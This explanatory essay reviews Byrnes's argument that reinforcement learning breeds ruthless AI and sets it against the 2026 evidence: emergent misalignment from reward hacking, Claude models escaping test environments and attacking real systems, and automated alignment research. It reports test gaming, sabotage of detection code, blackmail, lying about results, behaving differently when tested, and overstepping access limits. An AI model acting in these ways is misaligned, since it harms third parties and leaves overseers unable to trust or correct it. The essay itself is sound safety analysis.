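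Byrnes's account explains why RLHF hasn't produced scheming chatbots, but it relies on an algorithm that doesn't exist. With current algorithms, strong optimization against a learned judge has mostly produced nonsense. He predicts that better algorithms would produce dangerous plans instead, and he expects large amounts of RLVR to push language models in the same direction.

One reader thought statisticians had solved the problem decades ago, and proposed that the judge estimate its own uncertainty and subtract a large margin, such as five standard deviations, from each score. A familiar plan with a score of 6 and an uncertainty of 0.5 would then get 3.5, while a bizarre plan with a score of 9 and an uncertainty of 2 would get −1. Unlike a flat ban on strange ideas, this would encourage the AI to investigate the bizarre plan cautiously, since it might turn out to be good. The method would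 help when the judge can tell that it is uncertain, but not when it confidently mistakes a new kind of deception for honesty.

### Rewards modelled on human social drives

To avoid ruthlessness, Byrnes proposes rewarding an AI partly for what it is thinking. He believes the human brain already rewards itself this way. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, which endorses his general approach, describes the brain as having one part that learns from experience and another, mostly hardwired, that sets the goals and rewards. Byrnes estimates that the hardwired rewards behind compassion and following norms would take dozens to hundreds of lines of code. He wants to find out what those rewards are and adapt them for AI.

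*Reward Function Design* (2025) gives an example. An all-powerful being offers you a small bubble tea for your spouse if you press a button that vaporises a distant planet of happy aliens, and nobody will ever know. You refuse because the thought of the aliens suffering feels bad in itself. An AI with a behaviour-based reward would lose no reward by pressing the button, since its reward function can't detect what happens on the planet.

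People learn compassion mainly from those they can see and hear, yet they don't gradually unlearn it for everyone else. Byrnes suggests this is because part of the brain learns to recognise other people only while inborn cues, such as faces and voices, are present. At other times it still responds to thoughts about people but stops learning, so someone who gets away with hurting an absent friend doesn't learn to stop caring.

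In July 2026 he set out how he might use this in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He concentrates on two drives:

- **Sympathy Reward** makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering.
- **Approval Reward** makes it pleasant to think that people you admire think well of you. Someone who often imagines their reaction comes to take pride in being honest or helpful, even when alone.

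An AI with only sympathy could strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin. Byrnes hopes that pride in honesty and in respecting people's wishes would prevent this. He would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights.

He discusses three ways this could go wrong. The AI might sympathise with the wrong things, caring as little about people as people care about bacteria, or spending its resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Its honesty might depend on a fear of getting caught, which would disappear once it was far more powerful than everyone else. And its desire for particular outcomes might eventually displace its pride in behaving well.

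Byrnes hasn't resolved these worries. At the end of 2025, he wrote in *My AGI safety research* that he was still in "waist-deep mud", though in a different part than the year before. By July 2026 he had a tentative idea of what the AI should be like, a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" that would work out what to do next. He said many of his ideas were new to him and needed a lot of scrutiny. His theory of the brain also needs much more experimental evidence. And people may turn out kind only if they grow up with a human body, among other people and at human speed.

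A reader pointed out that an AI rewarded for its thoughts might still learn to produce whatever internal signal the reward function counts as sincerity, even without being sincere. Byrnes partly agreed, because his pessimistic argument also applies to some rewards for thoughts. Kind people exist, which is good evidence that a suitable reward function is possible, but as of mid-2026 nobody could write one.

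### Can an AI care about more than outcomes?

Byrnes's plan requires an AI that cares about how it acts as well as what it achieves. He reads Yudkowsky as expecting a superintelligence to be close to a pure consequentialist, an AI that judges plans only by the future they lead to. Such an AI would resist being switched off, because it couldn't then bring about the future it wants. Yudkowsky therefore thinks it would be very hard to make a superintelligence corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down.

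One reason to expect an AI to pursue outcomes consistently is that inconsistent preferences can lead to pointless losses. Yudkowsky illustrated this in 2017 with a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back. After 1,000 rounds of this, the customer has lost $20 and still has a pineapple pizza. To avoid such losses, anyone with preferences about future states of the world has to rank those states consistently, which amounts to maximizing a measure of how good the future is.

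Shah replied in 2018 that this doesn't follow if the customer also cares about what happens along the way. Byrnes gives the example of a customer who doesn't care about pizza but loves making the waiter run back and forth, and so gets a lot of entertainment for $20. Preferences about whole histories can make any behaviour consistent, so consistency alone doesn't imply that an AI cares only about the final result.

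Byrnes therefore suggests mixed preferences. An AI that makes paperclips could score each plan on how many paperclips there will eventually be and on whether people remain in control throughout. "Throughout" matters because an AI that only wanted people to be in control at the end could imprison them, take over the world and hand it back later.

The AI's choice also depends on how it combines the two scores. Suppose it averages them. Asking for permission gets 6 for paperclips and 9 for control, an average of 7.5. Seizing every factory gets 10 and 0, an average of 5, so the AI asks for permission. But if the paperclip score has no upper limit and seizing the factories gets 100 for paperclips, the average rises to 50 and the AI seizes them.

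Byrnes considers three reasons why mixed preferences might not last:

| Why pure consequentialism might win | Byrnes's reply |
|---|---|
| Purely consequentialist AIs would outcompete the others | An AI with mixed preferences could still be strong enough to stop any rival from appearing |
| As an AI reflected on its goals, its concern for outcomes would overpower the rest | Probably wrong or overstated, since an AI can apply its full intelligence to being a good friend |
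| Training would select whatever gets the most reward | A real danger with behaviour-based rewards, but perhaps not with other kinds |

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* thought Byrnes had misread Yudkowsky, who might not reject mixed preferences. Byrnes acknowledged this possibility in a note added to the post, but he still thinks Yudkowsky treats pure consequentialism as a strong default.

The same commenter also objected that rules may not pass to an AI's successors. An AI that wants more people to be alive has a reason to build successors that want this too, but an AI that merely dislikes committing murder itself has no such reason. The commenter compared the second AI to someone who is disgusted by insects and happily gets somebody else, or a robot, to pick them up.

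Byrnes answered that an AI would pass on to its successors some preferences about how things happen. An AI that wanted people to always stay in control would want its successors to respect this, because it would care about the state of the world, not only its own actions. He also thinks you are still a bad friend if you build a robot to murder your friend rather than doing it yourself. The commenter agreed that this kind of goal could be stable, but thought the versions with the fewest loopholes looked more like concern for consequences than like rules.

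They eventually agreed that simple prohibitions are fragile, because an AI can obey them while building something that doesn't. They also agreed that goals about what should remain true of the world are sturdier, but that someone would still have to find a reward function that produces them.

### The optimists' reply

Matthew Barnett, who has debated these questions with Byrnes, thinks language models have already weakened the older worry that an AI would follow instructions too literally, like a genie. He says GPT-4 "generally does what I intend rather than what I literally asked". He doesn't expect near-future AI to fail badly at tasks like filling a cauldron, which the sorcerer's apprentice gave to an enchanted broom that kept pouring until the room flooded.

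This is good evidence that an AI can understand intentions and act on them. Byrnes accepts it for language models but not for AI that gets its goals from a reward function. Byrnes and Barnett also disagree about habits. According to Byrnes, Barnett holds that an AI with selfish reasons to cooperate in 95% of situations would also cooperate in the other 5%. Byrnes thinks people cooperate in that 5% because of their social instincts, and that an AI without those instincts would learn to tell the two kinds of situation apart.

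Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that realistic machine learning systems don't simply maximize their reward function. Training strengthens whatever processing led to the rewarded actions, so an AI rewarded for helping people might come to value helping. Pope also thinks developers have an advantage over evolution. Evolution couldn't discourage our ancestors from wanting ice cream because ice cream didn't exist, but developers can see what an AI does and avoid rewarding bad actions. Byrnes replies that developers can do this only for actions they detect.

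Whether RL makes an AI seek reward may depend on how varied its training is. *Physics of RL* describes a mathematical toy model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. With enough diversity, reward-seeking becomes dominant even if it starts out very improbable. This makes sense because a habit that works in one task may fail in another, whereas working out what earns reward helps in all of them. But the toy model doesn't show whether real training is diverse enough. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that other motives close to reward-seeking are about as plausible and carry different risks, so an AI that doesn't seek reward isn't necessarily safe.

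The most direct challenge to Byrnes is the proposal to start RL from a model that already behaves like a decent person. One reader thought it more than 50% likely that character training, repeated as the AI learned, would keep it nice. Byrnes doubts that the niceness would survive unlimited learning without human input. He also argues that a schemer can copy anything an honest AI does to earn reward, and can also break the rules when nobody will notice, so RL would at best favor neither.

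If RL is close to neutral, though, the starting point matters a lot. Training that rewards a sincerely honest AI and a careful schemer equally does little to change the honest one. The outcome then depends on how often breaking the rules goes unnoticed and earns more reward.

Another reader argued that this would be rare, because people who secretly exploit their friends tend to get found out. Developers can watch an AI much more closely than friends watch each other, by looking inside it and running the same situation many times. Byrnes replied that keeping up a false story is easy for someone who feels no guilt, and that a smart AI could recognise an artificial test. If developers found signs of scheming inside the AI and trained against them, it might only learn to hide them better.

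Byrnes describes three cases in which he would be confused if an AI turned out not to be ruthless, though he wouldn't necessarily change his mind. He would definitely be confused if a company had skipped pretraining and trained the AI only with RLVR. He would probably be confused if RL had made the AI's reasoning completely unreadable, and he might be if RL had given the AI abilities that its base model had practically no chance of showing. The first case would be the clearest test, but companies have little reason to run it because pretraining works so well.

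## Is reinforcement learning already making language models behave worse?

Byrnes thinks it is. *Foom & Doom 2* divides a language model's behaviour into niceness that lasts when circumstances change, niceness that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and everything else, such as rambling or bad temper. Byrnes draws a pie chart of their shares for each of three stages of training. After pretraining, rambling and bad temper are common, but lasting niceness is much more common than the treacherous kind, because people who write kindly are seldom plotting anything. RLHF then removes most of the visibly bad behaviour, and both kinds of niceness grow in proportion because they look the same to the people judging. Finally, RLVR rewards success by any means, and the treacherous share grows at the expense of the other two.

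Byrnes puts no numbers on the charts, but invented ones show how this could work:

| After | Lasting niceness | Treacherous niceness | Visibly bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 36% | 4% | 60% |
| RLHF | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| RLVR, if it doubles the ratio of treacherous to lasting niceness | 82% | 18% | 0% |

In this example, the model looks perfect both before and after RLVR, so nobody could test the prediction by watching its everyday behaviour. But Byrnes also expects RLVR to make models lie and cheat more in ways that people do notice, and he cites experienced users who said that the first reasoning models did this. Evidence that models cheated no more after heavy RL than before it would count against him, as would evidence that they behaved better as RL increased, even in situations that didn't look like tests. Finding the same faults in models trained without RL would suggest that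 something else can cause them.

### Teaching models to cheat

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They told a pretrained model about some ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL on tasks from Anthropic's own training where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to fake good behaviour and cooperate with malicious users, though no task had rewarded either. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

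The researchers then gave the model ordinary RLHF safety training with chat-style requests. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-style tests but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent, using tools to carry out a task over many steps. This resembles Byrnes's second chart, in which RLHF fixes only the behaviour that people can see.

Adding one line to the training instructions, telling the model that cheating was acceptable, reduced its misalignment in other tests by 75–90%, although it still cheated more than 99% of the time. This method is called inoculation prompting.

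The tasks rewarded cheating with or without that line, so the rewards alone can't explain the damage. The persona account can explain it, because cheating with permission, like writing insecure code that a user has asked for, is no evidence that the Assistant is a bad character. Byrnes accepts that inoculation prompting can limit the harm from RLVR, but still expects the overall effect to be bad. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when certain contexts trigger it.

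Another team trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied programming tasks with flaws they could find and exploit, without telling them how to cheat. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first. They also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks, especially programming ones. But they showed almost no misalignment on the six tests from Anthropic's study, except on one that Kimi had also sometimes failed before the training.

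This team even tried to provoke wider misalignment by telling GPT-OSS during training that reward hacking was terrible and that it must never do it. The model kept cheating but still showed no wider misalignment. The researchers suspect their models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general drive to get reward. They also think telling a model about reward hacking beforehand, as Anthropic did, may lead it to associate cheating with a malicious character.

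Other attempts have also had mixed results. When the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment on open models, the models reliably learned to cheat but only sometimes became misaligned in other ways. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that small Qwen 3 models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for opportunities. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that learned exploits carried over to other tasks only in limited ways. In several cases, though, the exploits lasted longer in models that learned them through RL than in models that copied them from another model.

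### The same faults without RL

The experiments that first revealed emergent misalignment trained models to imitate insecure code, without using rewards. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of such code. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

The team that trained Kimi and GPT-OSS repeated this experiment on both models, and both became broadly misaligned. So imitating bad code harmed these two models' general behavior more than RL that rewarded cheating did.

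Imitation may also explain some behaviour that looks ruthless. In staged tests, Claude threatened to blackmail people. Anthropic now believes this came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company says newer models no longer do it.

These cases show that a language model can become malicious without RLVR, but RLVR could still cause the same faults in another way or add different ones.

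### What large-scale RL did to one model

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a much larger experiment. Researchers used 80 real RL environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic scoring, to train a model as large as the company's Opus models. They chose environments where an earlier model had cheated during training or where reviewers had found that cheating was possible.

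The researchers then put the model into simulations based partly on the hacking incidents of summer 2026. It broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked other simulated systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Before the extra training, the model had never made an unauthorised attack in these simulations. None of the public Claude models they tested behaved as badly.

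The public models had also been through a lot of RL, but in environments that Anthropic had checked more carefully. They behaved better, which suggests that rewards for cheating caused most of the bad behaviour, rather than RL itself. Training the same starting model for just as long in repaired versions of the 80 environments would be a cleaner test.

The model that learned to cheat would do serious harm for a good score, but it behaved well when there was no obvious grader to satisfy. Ordinary alignment tests hardly revealed the problem, because many of them offer no score. The researchers found no sign that the model was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or get reward beyond its current task. It didn't seem to have any longer-term plan, so it wasn't quite the schemer that Byrnes predicts.

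Anthropic's normal training contains fewer faulty environments, but still some. In February, the company threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding many caveats to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April, Anthropic stopped changing its environments for about a month while it checked them. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration mistakes.

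### Do newer models behave better?

By several measures, newer Claude models behave better than older ones. Developers have greatly increased RL since 2024, so if it steadily eroded niceness, we might expect each new model to behave worse than the last.

| Measurement | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions in coding tests | Opus 4.6: 40–48% | Mythos Preview: 18–25% |
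| Severely harmful action in a simulated hacking exercise | Mythos 5: about 80% | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% |
| Cheating on tests that offer a tempting shortcut | Opus 5.5: about 30% | Fable 5.2: about 10% |
| Audits in which awareness of being tested affected a choice | Opus 5: 32%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5.5: 36% | Mythos 5.2: 43% |

The figures for destructive actions come from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, part of an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model. Researchers had written the start of the model's response, so the rates don't show how often it would take such actions on its own. Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos Preview getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. According to *Section 4a* of the same summary, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released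 and the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk. A more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

Progress hasn't been steady. Anthropic's system card for the next model in the series, Mythos 5, rated its alignment as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. But in Anthropic's later tests of reckless behaviour, Mythos 5 did much worse than other Claude models. The company's pre-release audits hadn't revealed such serious problems.

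Comparisons within a single model's training are also mixed. *Reward Hacking*, another part of the online summary, compares Mythos Preview's internal activity before and after post-training. Cheating on tasks increased more than any other kind of misbehaviour, and the researchers traced at least some of the effects to training data that had reinforced similar behaviour. This fits the dilution prediction, though post-training includes more than RL.

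Anthropic also looked for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies what it is doing. It found examples during RL, but the examples didn't become more common as training went on. Biased reasoning has generally decreased from one released model to the next. In a separate experiment, adding RL environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced it further.

The drop in cheating is harder to interpret. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of the tests. In the few cases that graders flagged, Fable had cheated and then lied about the numbers in its code, but it looked so honest that peralice first suspected the graders of making mistakes. Overall, it seemed to lie and exaggerate its success about as often as Opus 5.5.

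Peralice then took one test on which Fable cheated and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated 87% less often than the older one when the line was included, but only 40% less often when it wasn't. Much of the apparent progress therefore depended on telling the model about the test, though peralice ran these experiments in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative.

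There are also signs of this in Anthropic's own audits. In 43% of them, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. The effect could be large. If a model always behaved well in the 43% of audits in which it noticed the test, and misbehaved in 7% of the others, the audits would show a misbehaviour rate of 4%, but the rate in real use could be 7%.

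Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* found Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 much more misaligned in practice than their system cards would suggest. On tasks that are very hard to check, AI systems often seemed to barely try. We would expect this if training rewarded the appearance of success, though the post says the lack of effort probably has other causes too.

The evidence therefore varies by type of behaviour. Recent Claude models cheat less on many tests, reason with less bias and do better on the original blackmail tests. But they haven't clearly become more truthful about their own work, and they increasingly change their behaviour when they recognise a test, which makes the improvements less reassuring. Anthropic's blog has also described newer cases in which agents altered records or hid a code change. These results don't support a simple decline, and because they come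 from one company's models, they can't show whether competitors' models have changed in the same way.

### From Bing's threats to Claude's workarounds

Byrnes's prediction also concerns the kind of faults a model has. He says Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot had pretraining and supervised fine-tuning but no RL, though his source is another writer's online comment. He calls Bing's misbehaviour a very human kind of craziness, and contrasts it with the ruthless pursuit of goals he sees in models trained with RLVR.

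The incidents of 2026 look more like the second kind. Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find a secret piece of data in a simulated network. Anthropic stated in the instructions that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models were also running without their usual cyber safeguards.

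In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It then used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model wrote that it might do harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

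The other models weren't all as reckless. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but it usually continued when researchers reran the episode.

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem in an exercise where it deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

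In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it shouldn't have, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits in its own web-fetching tool. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

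Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the summer's hacking incidents and says they had minimal effects. It has still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

Bing's threats and declarations of love served no task, whereas Claude was trying to finish its assigned work. Anthropic found no sign in the four hacking cases that the models had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to avoid oversight. This fits a model that RL has taught to care too much about completing tasks, not one with a secret plan to betray its developers.

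But the contrast between human faults and RL faults is less clear than Byrnes suggests. People also cut corners to meet a target and convince themselves that the rules don't apply. Claude Fable 5 behaved much like this in a simulated business, where it called price fixing unethical and later found reasons to fix prices. The two generations of AI also had different opportunities to misbehave. Bing was a chatbot that couldn't hack anyone, so we don't know what it would have done with Claude's tools and a difficult exercise.

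### Faulty tasks, more autonomy or better detection?

Incidents could become more common even if models' motives stayed the same, because longer runs include more actions. A chatbot might take one or two actions before a person reads the result, while the models in the four hacking cases worked for 10 to 34 hours per run. If each action had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an incident, a run of ten actions would have a 0.1% chance of at least one incident, and a run of 1,000 actions would have a chance of nearly 10%.

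The exercises also made trouble more likely. A hacking test rewards persistence and looking for unexpected ways in. If the task can't be done within the set limits, an agent that keeps trying may go outside them. In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. The experiment with Opus 4.7 suggests that clear instructions about what a model may attack can prevent some of this, but they made much less difference to Mythos 5.

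An increase in reported incidents could also partly reflect companies searching harder for them. Anthropic found the first three hacking cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and didn't find the fourth, which dated from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Better detection can't explain the results of the experiment with 80 environments, though, because the researchers ran the same simulations on the model before and after its training.

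Faulty tasks are the best-supported explanation for the link between RL and bad behaviour. Anthropic found that environments in which a model can cheat, or can't succeed without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misalignment. It thinks these environments probably played some part in the summer's incidents but doesn't believe they were the only cause. Its researchers also couldn't trace Mythos 5's biased reasoning to a single origin.

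Byrnes uses the term "exchange rate" for how much RLVR increases treacherous behaviour, relative to lasting niceness, for a given gain in competence. He expects developers to reduce this increase by repairing their tasks, but he doesn't know whether they can eliminate it. The evidence so far is more favourable to RL, because environments designed to teach good behaviour have made models less biased and less inclined to cheat. But nobody has shown that developers can keep RL's overall effect on behaviour positive as they train more capable models on longer tasks.

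Whether reinforcement learning makes models behave worse depends largely on whether developers can check the training tasks fast enough. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating RL environments faster than it could vet them, and its human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. The company expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models improve. In a fast takeoff, AI systems could produce training tasks far more quickly, which would leave people even less time to check each one.

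## Could AI systems do the alignment work in time?

If people can't check AI systems quickly enough in a fast takeoff, other AI systems might do much of the checking. This is the main hope of many people who expect AI to automate AI research, because the same AI that speeds up capabilities research could also speed up alignment research. Anthropic argues in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) that safety research will increasingly need such automation to keep pace.

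Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), describes a race between two feedback loops. In one, better AI helps to build still more capable AI. In the other, people use AI that is already safe to improve three things:

- Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely. AI could do alignment research, or prove that important software has no security holes, which would leave a rogue AI with less to hack.
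- Risk evaluation is the ability to tell how dangerous the next step would be. AI could design and run tests, and make forecasts.
- Capability restraint is the ability to hold back when the next step is too dangerous. AI could help rivals negotiate an agreement and develop chips that let inspectors verify it.

The safety loop can succeed by outpacing the capabilities loop or by restraining it. Carlsmith thinks the best time to slow down may be a "sweet spot" when AI is capable enough to help a great deal but can't yet disempower humanity. He isn't sure that this period will occur or last long enough to use.

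Suppose the sweet spot covers two years of progress at the old rate. If AI progress becomes three times as fast, the sweet spot lasts eight months, and if progress becomes twelve times as fast, it lasts two months. The shorter time matters less if AI systems can do the safety work by themselves, because they would work faster too, but it matters a lot if people still have to judge the results.

### Each model helps to align the next

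*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical plan before criticising it. Developers first build an AI research agent and confirm that it isn't scheming. The agent then helps them estimate the probability that a slightly more capable successor is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the successor joins the team that assesses the next agent. People hand over more of the research with each new agent, until AI systems do nearly all of it.

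The steps have to be small enough for each agent to understand its successor, but smaller steps mean more handovers. If each assessment has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are all right is only 60%. At 99% each, it is 90%. A mistake could also make later ones more likely, since a scheming agent might deliberately approve a scheming successor.

How much people can trust the first agent depends partly on whether it learned its abilities by imitation. A model that learned by imitating careful human researchers has probably also learned to report awkward results, and reviewers will know how to look for most of its mistakes. If the model was instead trained with RL to win reviewers' approval, it will tend to make the mistakes they overlook.

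Suppose a human-like helper makes ten mistakes in a project. Reviewers find eight, so two remain. After training on the reviewers' verdicts, the helper makes four mistakes, all of kinds that reviewers miss. Its work now looks flawless to them but contains four undetected mistakes instead of two.

Today's models have some of both faults. Bowkis and colleagues note that on impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. They also expect AIs to make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. For example, an AI doing alignment research might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

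### What automated researchers have done so far

Anthropic researchers ran two large trials in 2026. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a small version of the problem of supervising an AI smarter than its supervisors. A weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. The agents had to find training methods that brought the strong model as close as possible to the accuracy it would reach with correct labels:

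gap recovered = (accuracy reached − weak model's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. They recovered 23% of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model would reach with correct labels. If those accuracies were 60% and 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would mean an accuracy of 64.6%. The agents recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000, but they had the advantage of being able to invent new methods and submit as many attempts as they liked for scoring.

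The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. One trick was to change a single answer, resubmit the whole set and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On a programming task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, instead of learning from the weak model. The researchers therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data. One worked on both mathematics and programming, the other only on mathematics. When they adapted one of the agents' best methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

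In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten faults, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. An agent would propose a method, train a model for about 30 minutes, see the model's scores on several public tests and try again. The best methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

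For comparison, 28 researchers with experience of these faults spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, typically within a working day. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning AI method was the best of about 150, so luck probably raised its score. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. They think people could build the tests, let AI systems search for promising methods, and then refine those methods.

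They also had a weaker model work on a stronger one, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. The two models were 2 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is less than two months of progress at the recent rate.

| Task for the AI | Comparison | AI's result | How well it held up |
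|---|---|---|---|
| Train a strong model on a weak model's labels | People recovered 23% of the gap | 97% | Mixed on new tasks, no clear gain in a production model |
| Reduce ten faults in small models | Best human idea for each of seven faults | Better on all seven | Improved unseen tests for all ten faults |
| Align an early Opus 4.8 | The released model scored 72% | 65% after about 60 hours | Score came from the kind of audit the AI was optimising |

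The last result came closest to the step-by-step plan, and it took only about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 was working towards a measure that people had already built. No AI in these trials had to decide whether its successor was safe.

Every winning method in the main August trial also made its model worse at following instructions, by about 10 to 12 percentage points for five of the faults. The methods still passed the check for lost abilities because it could reliably detect only larger drops. In some runs on sycophancy, the agents closed only 23% to 29% of the gap to a perfect score.

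The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements would survive a lot of RL on other tasks, which is when Byrnes expects good behaviour to erode. They later renamed the paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a narrower title that fits the evidence better.

### Work that only looks right

Byrnes objects in *Foom & Doom 1* that an unaligned AI won't care about solving alignment. He argues that at best it will care about impressing the people who read its work, and at worst it will try to deceive them. He adds that people have often been impressed by alignment ideas that turned out to be wrong.

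In the August trial, a good score on an unseen test was harder to fake than a persuasive report. Each agent also had to describe its method before seeing any results, and a second copy of Claude checked that the code matched the description. After the runs, another monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, but none of the 39 became a reported result. In most of them, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score, which human scientists also do.

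This is encouraging for problems with a good test, but the monitor could count only the cheating it detected. The monitor and the agents were also the same model, so they may have shared blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

Many alignment questions have no such test. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, call a research task "crisp" if experts can readily agree whether the answer is right, as with a proof, and "fuzzy" if they can't. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is consistently wrong, because even an honest AI that learns from those judgements will repeat the errors. Their argument is broader than Byrnes's because it applies even if the AI isn't scheming.

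Such tasks include judging how much a test shows about real use and combining many pieces of evidence. Suppose an AI produces ten studies, each finding no sign that its successor is scheming, and people initially think scheming is 50% likely. A model that isn't scheming would pass all ten, while a schemer would have a 50% chance of passing each one. If the studies are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%.

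Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models work, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a schemer would pass every study. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, roughly 90 times higher than before, though no single paper has changed. AI-written papers are especially likely to have hidden connections like this, because copies of one model may have written them all.

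Scientists have also shared mistaken assumptions. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. If alignment researchers share a mistaken assumption, they might discover it by releasing a dangerous AI.

Amplified oversight uses trusted AI systems to try to make hard judgements easier. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until the disagreement depends on one small point that a person can check. This could work well for an argument in which every step must hold. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that it would work for a safety assessment built from many uncertain, connected pieces of evidence, since a person could check each piece correctly and still combine them wrongly. They propose testing such methods by having non-experts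 judge questions that experts can answer. They report minimal progress so far on training AI to do the hardest fuzzy tasks well.

### Is superintelligence easier to build than to align?

Byrnes's second objection, about timing, is that there would be no "sweet spot" in Carlsmith's sense. He expects that once an AI of the new kind can contribute to alignment research at all, inventing superintelligence will be very easy for it. By then, building superintelligence would take only a little more trial and error, while aligning it would still take difficult conceptual work on problems nobody has met before.

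Language models don't fit this description, because they have already found useful alignment methods without being able to build superintelligence on their own. Byrnes's view that they will remain ordinary research aids now seems too pessimistic for problems with clear scores. In the August trial, agents that chose their own research directions did about as well as agents that started from an expert's idea. In April, though, agents made much faster progress when people gave each one a different broad direction, because otherwise they soon converged on a few similar approaches.

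A weaker form of the objection, which is harder to answer, is that AI might help with both alignment and capabilities research but help more with capabilities. Developers can make a model more capable by training it, measuring its score and trying again. But they can't test whether a model would seize power by giving it the chance, so they have to rely on indirect tests. Carlsmith agrees that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate.

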